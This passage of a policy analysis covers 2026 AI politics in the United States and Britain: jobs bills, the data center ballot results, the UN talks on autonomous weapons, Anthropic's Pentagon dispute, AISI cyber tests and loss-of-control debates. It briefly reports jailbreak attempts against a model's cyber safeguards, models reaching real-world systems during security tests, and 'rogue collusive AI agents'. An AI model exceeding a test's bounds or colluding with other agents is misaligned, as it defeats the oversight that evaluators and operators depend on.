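The bills differed in more than their subject, which limits what the comparison can show. SB 7 would have put duties on employers across the state, while SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, put its heaviest duties on a few rich companies and mostly required them to disclose their practices. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill by Wiener that would have exposed developers to liability for catastrophes. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which shaped SB 53. SB 1047 failed even with the backing of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union,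 whose support safety advocates had sought, as Leicht notes in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*. Cost and breadth may explain all three decisions better than the kind of harm each bill addressed.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In June, the California Policy Lab launched a tracker of AI-related job loss, developed with the state's employment department and based on unemployment insurance claims (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026, *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*). Other states also started with disclosure, and by December three of them required companies to report AI's part in layoffs, according to Giella.

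New York followed a similar order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, in December 2025. In August 2026, union leaders were still urging her to sign a bill requiring private employers to report how AI was affecting their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In both states, the jobs measures that advanced in 2026 were about gathering information. If the pattern lasts, reporting may be the part of each agenda that governors accept most easily.

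### Who would join a jobs coalition

Unions whose members do work exposed to AI are the best-organized supporters of the jobs agenda. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects endorsements for the trust-fund bill. In it, Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, a union best known for its truck drivers, praised the bill's focus on "the dignity of work." Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, approved of its tax on large technology companies and wrote that "innovation and safety are not opposing concepts." The bill is about taxes, training and benefits, so her remark shows how easily people can use "safety" for the jobs agenda as well as for catastrophic risk.

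Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also welcomed the bill, although she co-wrote the SIEPR review that found AI's effect on overall employment was probably small. The two positions are compatible, since it makes sense to prepare for job losses before they happen. The coalition can therefore begin work without proof of mass job loss.

Economic populists in both parties are the second source of support. When Hawley introduced the reporting bill, he warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% in five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted the same range, so the populists' case relies on forecasts from the companies they distrust. Republicans are divided over protecting jobs. Leicht pointed to a fight in December 2024 over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. Trump's populist supporters, unlike his allies in the technology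 industry, were willing to give up some growth to protect American jobs. The industry mostly won, but Leicht thought the dispute would return more harshly if voters began losing their jobs to AI.

The parties also want different laws. Free Systems found that Democratic state legislators mostly proposed limits on monitoring workers and on automated hiring and firing, while Republicans preferred collecting data and planning for workforce changes. The Warner–Hawley bill sticks to what both parties support, which helps explain why it has sponsors from both and would do so little.

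Young graduates have the clearest grievance but no union or similar organization to press it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the *Newsweek* audience that even skilled programmers among Stanford's students feared displacement, according to Mills. People who have never had a job in their field have no workplace to organize in, and many will settle for other work.

The coalition's main split is inside the labor movement. Construction unions have generally supported building data centers, which need electricians, pipefitters and laborers. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing add jobs in November. AI is currently a source of wages for these workers, while a teacher or an office worker may see it as a threat to theirs.

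A bill such as Kelly's can hold both groups together because it taxes the boom without stopping it. O'Brien praised it for ensuring that AI "protects and creates good jobs," which can include construction jobs. A halt to construction would divide the groups, and so would strict limits on AI development, the most ambitious part of the safety agenda, because smaller models would need fewer data centers. Testing before release and incident reporting would do little harm to construction workers, so a jobs coalition could accept both without losing the building trades.

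## Data centers and electricity bills as the economic issue that reached the ballot

Politicians discussed jobs more than any other economic worry about AI, but Americans got to vote directly on the worry about electricity bills. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers, and opponents of development won almost all of them. None of the measures dealt with layoffs or AI model safety.

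### How AI became an argument about power, water and land

Data centers need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A town council has no say over how a company tests an AI model, but it can refuse to rezone a farm for a data center, and in many places residents can overturn the council's approval. People with very different complaints about AI could therefore use the same local process, as could people who had no opinion of AI but disliked the noise.

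Voters turned against data centers in about a year. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 65% of voters supported building them across the United States in March 2025 and 14% were opposed. By April 2026, about 36% were in support and 53% were opposed. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that the share of Americans against a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

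Early local campaigns were about taxes and nuisance. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on any tax increment financing district above $10 million. Such districts use the extra property tax from a development to pay for its roads and other costs. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls the measure the first of its kind. Governing reported that Monterey Park, California, voted in June to ban data centers after residents complained of noise, air pollution and electricity rates, although the developer had already withdrawn. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organizers had been fighting similar projects for years.

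A small cost can reduce support for a local data center. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a January poll in which 37% supported a local data center and 28% opposed it. Nearly a third of supporters changed their minds when told it would cost local households $5 a month, and only a third of the original supporters still backed it at $50 a month. That would cut support from 37% of all respondents to about 25% at $5 and 12% at $50.

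Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters thought a new data center nearby would raise their electricity bill. But *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports polling in April suggesting that many Americans cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community.

Opposition to data centers crosses party lines because higher electricity bills and noise affect Republicans and Democrats alike. In a summer survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area. For *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Republican in northern Virginia who thought data centers helped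 the country compete with other nations but worried about their electricity use.

Democrats are more opposed than Republicans, though. In a July poll reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home.

Members of Congress are further apart on data centers than voters are. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (eager to speed it up). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. A bill that combined limits on data centers with testing of AI models could therefore make testing a partisan issue, which it is not now.

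### The results of November 3

Opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed development. Nine of the 40 results were not binding. Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year.

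Only Harwood, North Dakota, voted the other way. According to Lundry, about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted there rejected a proposal to require outside review and a hearing before big industrial projects could be approved. The proposal covered data centers, but its ballot wording did not mention them, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood wanted one.

Lundry, who built a separate tracker, counted 47 measures, 46 of them wins for restriction. Much of the difference from Ballotpedia's count seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counted seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia three. The side favoring restriction received 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. The size of the majority depended on what the ballot asked.

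| Type of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87% of the vote and requires developers who want certain tax breaks to post a bond. Voters were much more willing to stop a data center than to approve a new procedure. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

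These places are not representative of the country. Ohio alone held 21 of the votes, and measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are angry enough to collect signatures. Exit polls are a better guide to national opinion. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. Opposition was also 76% in NBC's exit poll and about three-quarters in the AP Voter Poll.

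### The governor's race in Texas

The result with the largest consequences for the industry was in Texas, where the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she promised an immediate moratorium on new permits until the legislature passed protections for Texans. She wanted developers to hire union labor, stop using non-disclosure agreements and prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water. She also wanted to end their subsidies and give communities a say in where they build.

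Both candidates supported a pause on data center permits and differed mainly over what would end it. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing the permits until audits of the grid and water supply were finished, less than a year after he called Texas "the epicenter of AI development." He could lift the pause after the audits, whereas Hinojosa wants new laws first. Foxhall (2026) notes in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that the legislature meets in January.

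Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers." Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

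### A mandate against AI or anger about living costs

One reading of the election is that voters turned against AI itself. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, called the election "an AI earthquake" and took the results as a demand for rules on both AI and data centers (Curi, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on exit polls in which a majority of voters called data centers an important factor.

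Some evidence supports this reading. Mills reported that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus groups call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works." Some participants wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them, and hearing that data centers support GPS and Netflix did not reassure them. In Annenberg's survey, opposition was highest among people under 30, at 70%, and Pew's surveys found that concern about AI rose sharply in the same age group between 2024 and 2026.

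Lundry instead reads the election as one about affordability, with data centers as the part of the problem voters could see. Towns can vote on whether to allow a data center, but not on grocery prices. In the survey that OpenAI paid for, 23% named higher electricity bills as their biggest worry about data centers, while 15% named AI's harms, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 38% chose the economy and 10% chose data centers. Buchanan's finding that AI drove only 1% of votes also fits Lundry's reading.

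Annenberg's trend is stronger evidence because OpenAI had no part in it. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, to 61%, while views of AI overall held steady. If growing hostility to AI had caused the rise, views of AI should have worsened too. Change Research also found 55% opposition when its description of data centers mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't. That small difference is weaker evidence, since by April 2026 many people would have thought of AI anyway.

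The defeat of politicians who favored AI is weak evidence that they lost because of it. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had scores at the pro-AI end of its scale. But 2026 was a bad year for Republicans, and the article does not give the share of winning Republicans with similar scores.

On balance, the evidence favors the cost-of-living reading for the national election, though the local votes were also about control. In the OpenAI-funded survey, 28% said their vote was affected by politicians not listening, more than the 23% who cited the facilities. Lundry also describes a Stockton University poll in New Jersey, in which 40% opposed data centers nationally, 52% in the state and 65% in their own town. People who mainly object to AI would have less reason to care where a data center is built.

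Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, warned against treating the opposition as a national mandate, because some places want the development. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford thought that wider anxieties about AI shaped how people saw the buildings, but he did not consider complaints about bills and water irrational. A voter can have both concerns, but the distinction matters because developers can address the local complaints with money. If companies pay for new power lines and give households credits on their bills, many opponents may be satisfied, even though the models trained in the data centers will be no safer.

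Politicians are already combining catastrophic AI risk with economic complaints. In a victory speech quoted by Curi, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that Silicon Valley's leaders "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that AI risks human extinction. Ossoff made extinction part of a complaint about the rich, which could bring the danger to new audiences or make it one more item in the case against billionaires.

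### What a pause in Texas would do to frontier AI

A moratorium could slow the most advanced AI, whatever voters' reasons for supporting one. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the election, includes a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states is already under construction, so a pause would mainly affect capacity due in 2028.

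Curi, citing the same firm, put Texas at 41% of new US capacity in 2028, but Barkin and colleagues put it at close to 30%. The higher number seems to be the state's share of the 43.5 gigawatts due in 13 states that the firm examined. Forty-one percent of 43.5 is about 18 gigawatts, which is 29% of the national total. The calculation below uses 18 gigawatts and four assumptions:

- Without a pause, the Texas capacity would open evenly through 2028, at 1.5 gigawatts a month.
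- Every Texas project needs a permit, and each month of the pause delays it by a month.
- Projects that move to another state open on their original dates.
- Construction elsewhere stays on schedule.

The shortfall at the end of 2028 is then 1.5 gigawatts multiplied by the length of the pause in months and by the share of projects that stay in Texas. The country as a whole would be adding about 5.2 gigawatts a month, so dividing the shortfall by 5.2 gives its equivalent in months of national construction.

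| Length of the pause, from September 2026 | No projects move | A quarter move | Half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, if permits resume in December | 4.5 GW (0.9 months) | 3.4 GW (0.7 months) | 2.3 GW (0.4 months) |
| 8 months, to the end of the legislative session in May 2027 | 12 GW (2.3 months) | 9 GW (1.7 months) | 6 GW (1.2 months) |
| 12 months, until new laws take effect | 18 GW (3.5 months) | 13.5 GW (2.6 months) | 9 GW (1.7 months) |

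Even a year-long pause that applied to every project would therefore set national capacity back by about three and a half months at the end of 2028. If Texas did account for 41% of national additions, each of these estimates would be about 40% higher, and the eight-month pause would set capacity back by up to 3.3 months.

The second assumption probably overstates the delay. Hinojosa's moratorium would exempt projects already under construction, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026). Some other projects may already have their permits. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an earlier SemiAnalysis audit of local moratoriums. They covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity but were likely to delay only 2.3 gigawatts, because most did not cover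 a project's site, the permit it needed or the time when it needed it. A statewide freeze is harder to avoid than a local one.

The last two assumptions may understate the effect. Nine of the 20 major-party nominees for governor in the states SemiAnalysis studied wanted a pause, and the other 11 wanted conditions. Both groups were split about evenly between the parties. The firm estimated that if every candidate who wanted a pause won, their states would hold roughly 30 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2028. Delaying all of it by eight months would reduce capacity by 20 gigawatts, or just under four months of national construction, and companies leaving Texas would have fewer places to go.

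The effect on the most advanced models could be smaller than the effect on total capacity, because a developer short of computing power could limit customers' use to protect its largest training run. But a company whose next big site is in Texas could lose much more capacity than the national average.

### What a moratorium leaves alone, and the case for buying time

A moratorium on new permits would not affect data centers already operating. Developers could keep training models in them and make those models more capable by using the same computers more efficiently. The moratorium would not require anyone to test a model before release, report an incident or protect a model from theft. It would not apply to Chinese laboratories or to American companies' data centers abroad. Persily named testing before release and incident reporting as separate safeguards, and thought existing liability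 law was inadequate for existential risk.

A pause would plausibly still reduce catastrophic risk. If larger models need more computing power, a shortage delays dangerous abilities and gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems and lawmakers more time to write testing rules. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and good safety laws are years away might reasonably accept a few months gained by people whose real concern is their electricity bill.

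The value of the delay depends on what developers do with it. Safety research also uses computing power, and a company under pressure might cut that research before it cuts the training of its next model. Delayed projects could also open close together once permits resume, giving developers the postponed capacity over a short period. Hinojosa's conditions for ending the pause concern bills, water, labor and local consent, so the legislature could meet them all and reopen construction without learning anything about whether the next models are safe.

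## What would follow if weapons became the leading concern

Unlike anger about data centers, fear of weapons could lead governments to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and some agencies already run such tests. But people use the word "weapons" for two different worries about AI. One is that armed forces will let AI systems select and attack targets without a human making the decision. The other is that someone will use AI to build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon.

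Worries about autonomous weapons and about misuse of AI call for different remedies. Requiring an officer to approve every strike would not stop a terrorist from asking a model how to spread a disease, nor would testing models for knowledge of diseases put an officer in charge of a drone. The two worries also have different supporters, since disarmament campaigners want to restrain armed forces, while many of the officials most alarmed by misuse work in defense or intelligence. The safety agenda has far more in common with the measures against misuse.

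### Human control over the use of force

Most governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons want binding rules, but they failed to get them in 2026. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Before a November conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They wanted to finish within a year, and more than 100 states favored a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *Guardian*.

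The conference agreed only to keep working until 2028 on an accord that may not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also named the United States among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of the year. Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year."

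Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for land mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined those treaties, and a ban without them would not bind some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

Public opinion helps campaigners somewhat, since large majorities of American voters in both parties want a human to make the final decision on a lethal strike. But a government can agree with those voters and still refuse to bind itself. In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, DW reported. He said this during a contract dispute with Anthropic, mainly over whether a private company could hold the Pentagon to such limits.

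### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

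Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that proper guardrails for them did not exist. He still thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

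Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use." At a February 24 meeting, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

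President Trump ended the negotiation about an hour before the deadline by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

Both sides had said they did not want AI to run fully autonomous weapons at that point, so the disagreement was mostly about who should decide. The Pentagon had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier's terms are a weak safeguard when a competitor offers looser ones. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. Anthropic's best reply was that "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. If the United States had joined a binding treaty of the kind that failed in Geneva, some of these uses would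 have been unlawful, leaving less for a contract to settle.

Each side has so far won a victory in court, because Hegseth used two different laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei "we are very close here" about contract language the day after Hegseth formally made the designation.

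In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It relied on a 2018 law that covers any person who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts, the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

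People who fear loss of control often start from the fact that nobody fully understands how AI models work or can predict what they will do. The judges in the majority started from the same fact but concluded that the Pentagon could drop a supplier it did not trust. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it was "still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the opinion, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas described the danger as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," which treats the safeguards as part of the threat. Yet in the San Francisco case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so replacing it with a competitor's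 product would leave the Pentagon with a system just as hard to predict.

### Testing, security and export controls

Officials who worry about misuse first need to know what a model could help an attacker do. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that make a public model refuse harmful requests, so that the results indicate what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals. They then give the model tasks that would challenge a skilled attacker and compare the results with a threshold set in advance. A model that crosses the threshold should get stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

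On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). In April, the best model AISI had tested could break into only a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks with good security teams might be harder to break into.

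Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that threshold. OpenAI still released the model, with added safeguards. In tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve.

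These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Securing the weights means limiting which employees can access them, protecting them from foreign spies and detecting attempts to copy them. This security matters more as models become more capable, because a thief would get a more dangerous tool.

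Export controls act at an earlier stage, by limiting rivals' access to the advanced chips needed to train and run powerful models. They might reduce misuse by a hostile state, but their supporters usually have a wider aim. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for strong controls on chips "to ensure a democratic advantage." Chip controls don't limit what American laboratories build, so someone can support them and oppose every other part of the safety agenda.

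British officials responded to the evidence about cyberattacks mostly by asking organizations to improve their own defenses. In response to AISI's result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organizations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported. In November its head, Richard Horne, had blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" and said AI had not invented new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC also called for urgent investment in resilience in *Cyber chief* (2026).

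In Entman's terms, Horne named old weaknesses in software as the cause, which makes repairing them the remedy. Repairing them is sensible and would help against any attacker, including an AI system acting on its own. But governments could follow all of this advice without giving AI developers any new duties. The NCSC's job is to advise organizations on their security, so ministers who write AI law might draw other conclusions from the same tests.

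### The people behind each cause

The campaign against autonomous weapons has moral authority but little power over the countries it most needs to persuade. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, calls for new law to ensure human control over force and appeals to technology workers to join it. Pope Leo XIV has also urged quick action, and ABC News reports that he and many humanitarian groups have presented the issue as an existential debate. They seem to mean that machines should not decide who dies, but a newspaper reader could easily confuse this with the claim that AI could end humanity.

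Engineers have more leverage because AI companies need them. According to Fortune (2026), more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, in February for limits on military use of its Gemini models similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists Anthropic's other supporters in court, including Catholic theologians, retired senior officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and several technology trade associations. Many of them probably cared more about the government's power to punish a company than about weapons. A trade association can oppose both a blacklist and the licensing of AI models, so this alliance might split over a treaty or a testing law.

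Defense and intelligence officials have less public support, but they have budgets, secret information and direct access to heads of government. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defenses: "The timeline is not years, it is months." *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports similar concerns from the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official and the chair of the G20's Financial Stability Board. It also notes that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. Officials were acting on tests and expert judgment before any disaster, which voters seldom do.

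Anthropic has worked with both groups. Weeks after Trump cut the company off, it offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it briefed officials at several agencies before giving outsiders access. Amodei discussed cooperation with senior White House officials on April 17, and according to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Judge Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear the company. It also suggests that an administration hostile to limits on its own weapons may still welcome help against other people's. In his March statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had far more in common with the department than differences, a position that separates him from disarmament campaigners.

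### What the safety agenda would gain and lose

The table compares the main measures. The last two columns are judgments, since nobody has measured the effects on loss of control.

| Measure | Who must act | Likeliest supporters | Effect on the risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on human control over force | Governments and their armed forces | Disarmament and religious groups, most states at the Geneva talks | Small, since it covers only weapons |
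| Contract limits on military use | AI developers | Engineers, civil liberties groups | Small, and only while suppliers hold firm |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Developers and government testers | Security officials, safety groups | Useful if testers also study what models do against instructions |
| Security for model weights | Developers | Security officials, safety groups | Little, except by keeping models from careless users |
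| Export controls on chips | Chip makers and governments | Security officials, politicians worried about China | Unclear, since they may slow rivals but also intensify the race |
| Repairs to vulnerable software | Every organization with a network | Cyber agencies, security companies | Some, by giving a rogue system fewer ways in |

Treating AI as a security problem would give the safety agenda the support of a part of government able to act, which it mostly lacks. Testing a model's ability to attack networks requires people who know how real attacks work, many of whom work for the state. AISI built its harder simulations in consultation with the NCSC between April and December. Security arguments may also win over some conservatives, because messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and older people. Republican politicians who reject licensing as red tape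 might accept it for a model that could help a terrorist, but they could do so without accepting limits on the military.

Secrecy is the most immediate problem. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or the risk scores that the government version records. If a model behaved dangerously on a classified network, its developer and the researchers who could explain the behavior might never find out, because incident reporting depends on somebody being free to report. Some secrecy is justified, since a public account of how a model helped attackers could help other attackers. Judges are also reluctant to intervene. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing harm to a single company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

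Security framing also encourages racing. If people mainly fear that a rival will get a dangerous capability first, the obvious response is to get it sooner, and limits on development seem to help the rival. Hegseth's January memo had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," and even Amodei opened his defense of the two restrictions with the need to "defeat our autocratic adversaries." Rivals can still agree to restraint, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear weapons, partly because each could check the other's missiles by satellite. But nobody can yet count AI models that way, and the United States and Russia were both among the obstacles in Geneva.

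Loss of control would be the largest omission. Security officials usually ask which person or state might use a model, and against whom. Martin reported that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. An agency concerned with attackers can treat such incidents as a preview of what criminals will soon do and tell hospitals to update their software. That would be worthwhile, but someone worried about control would also want to know whether the models went beyond the test because of a tester's mistake or their own choices, and whether they would do it again with nobody watching.

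## What would follow if existential risk remained a public issue of its own

Existential risk would remain a separate issue if politicians treated the loss of human control over AI as a problem with its own remedies, whatever they did about jobs, electricity bills or weapons. By December 2026, members of Congress had begun to do this. They had made three proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which seems to deal with employment. In election campaigns, however, candidates who talked about extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) usually connected it to an economic complaint.

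### The politicians who raised it

After winning reelection in Georgia by a wide margin, Senator Jon Ossoff brought up extinction in his victory speech as part of a complaint about billionaires. Curi describes him as a contender for the presidency in 2028, so the theme may return in the next campaign.

According to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026), Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He also called AI the most important issue of the election, tied it explicitly to jobs and affordability, and attacked his Republican opponent over Elon Musk's political spending. Voters could support El-Sayed for any of these reasons, so the race was a poor test of how many people wanted the ban.

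Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, put human control of AI first in remarks on November 30, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep that control, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He is less ambitious at home, where he wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. The G20 works by consensus and its members include the United States, China and Russia,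 so a compact may not bind any AI company.

Recent incidents had given politicians examples to cite. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had heard about an existential threat for years, and that developers were now losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to attack computer systems. Trump administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months before that. They therefore worried first about hacking, and loss of control became a prominent concern over the summer.

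Kobe Yank-Jacobs had feared that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. The incidents of 2026 were warnings more than disasters, and they seem to have influenced lawmakers more than voters, few of whom based their vote on AI in November.

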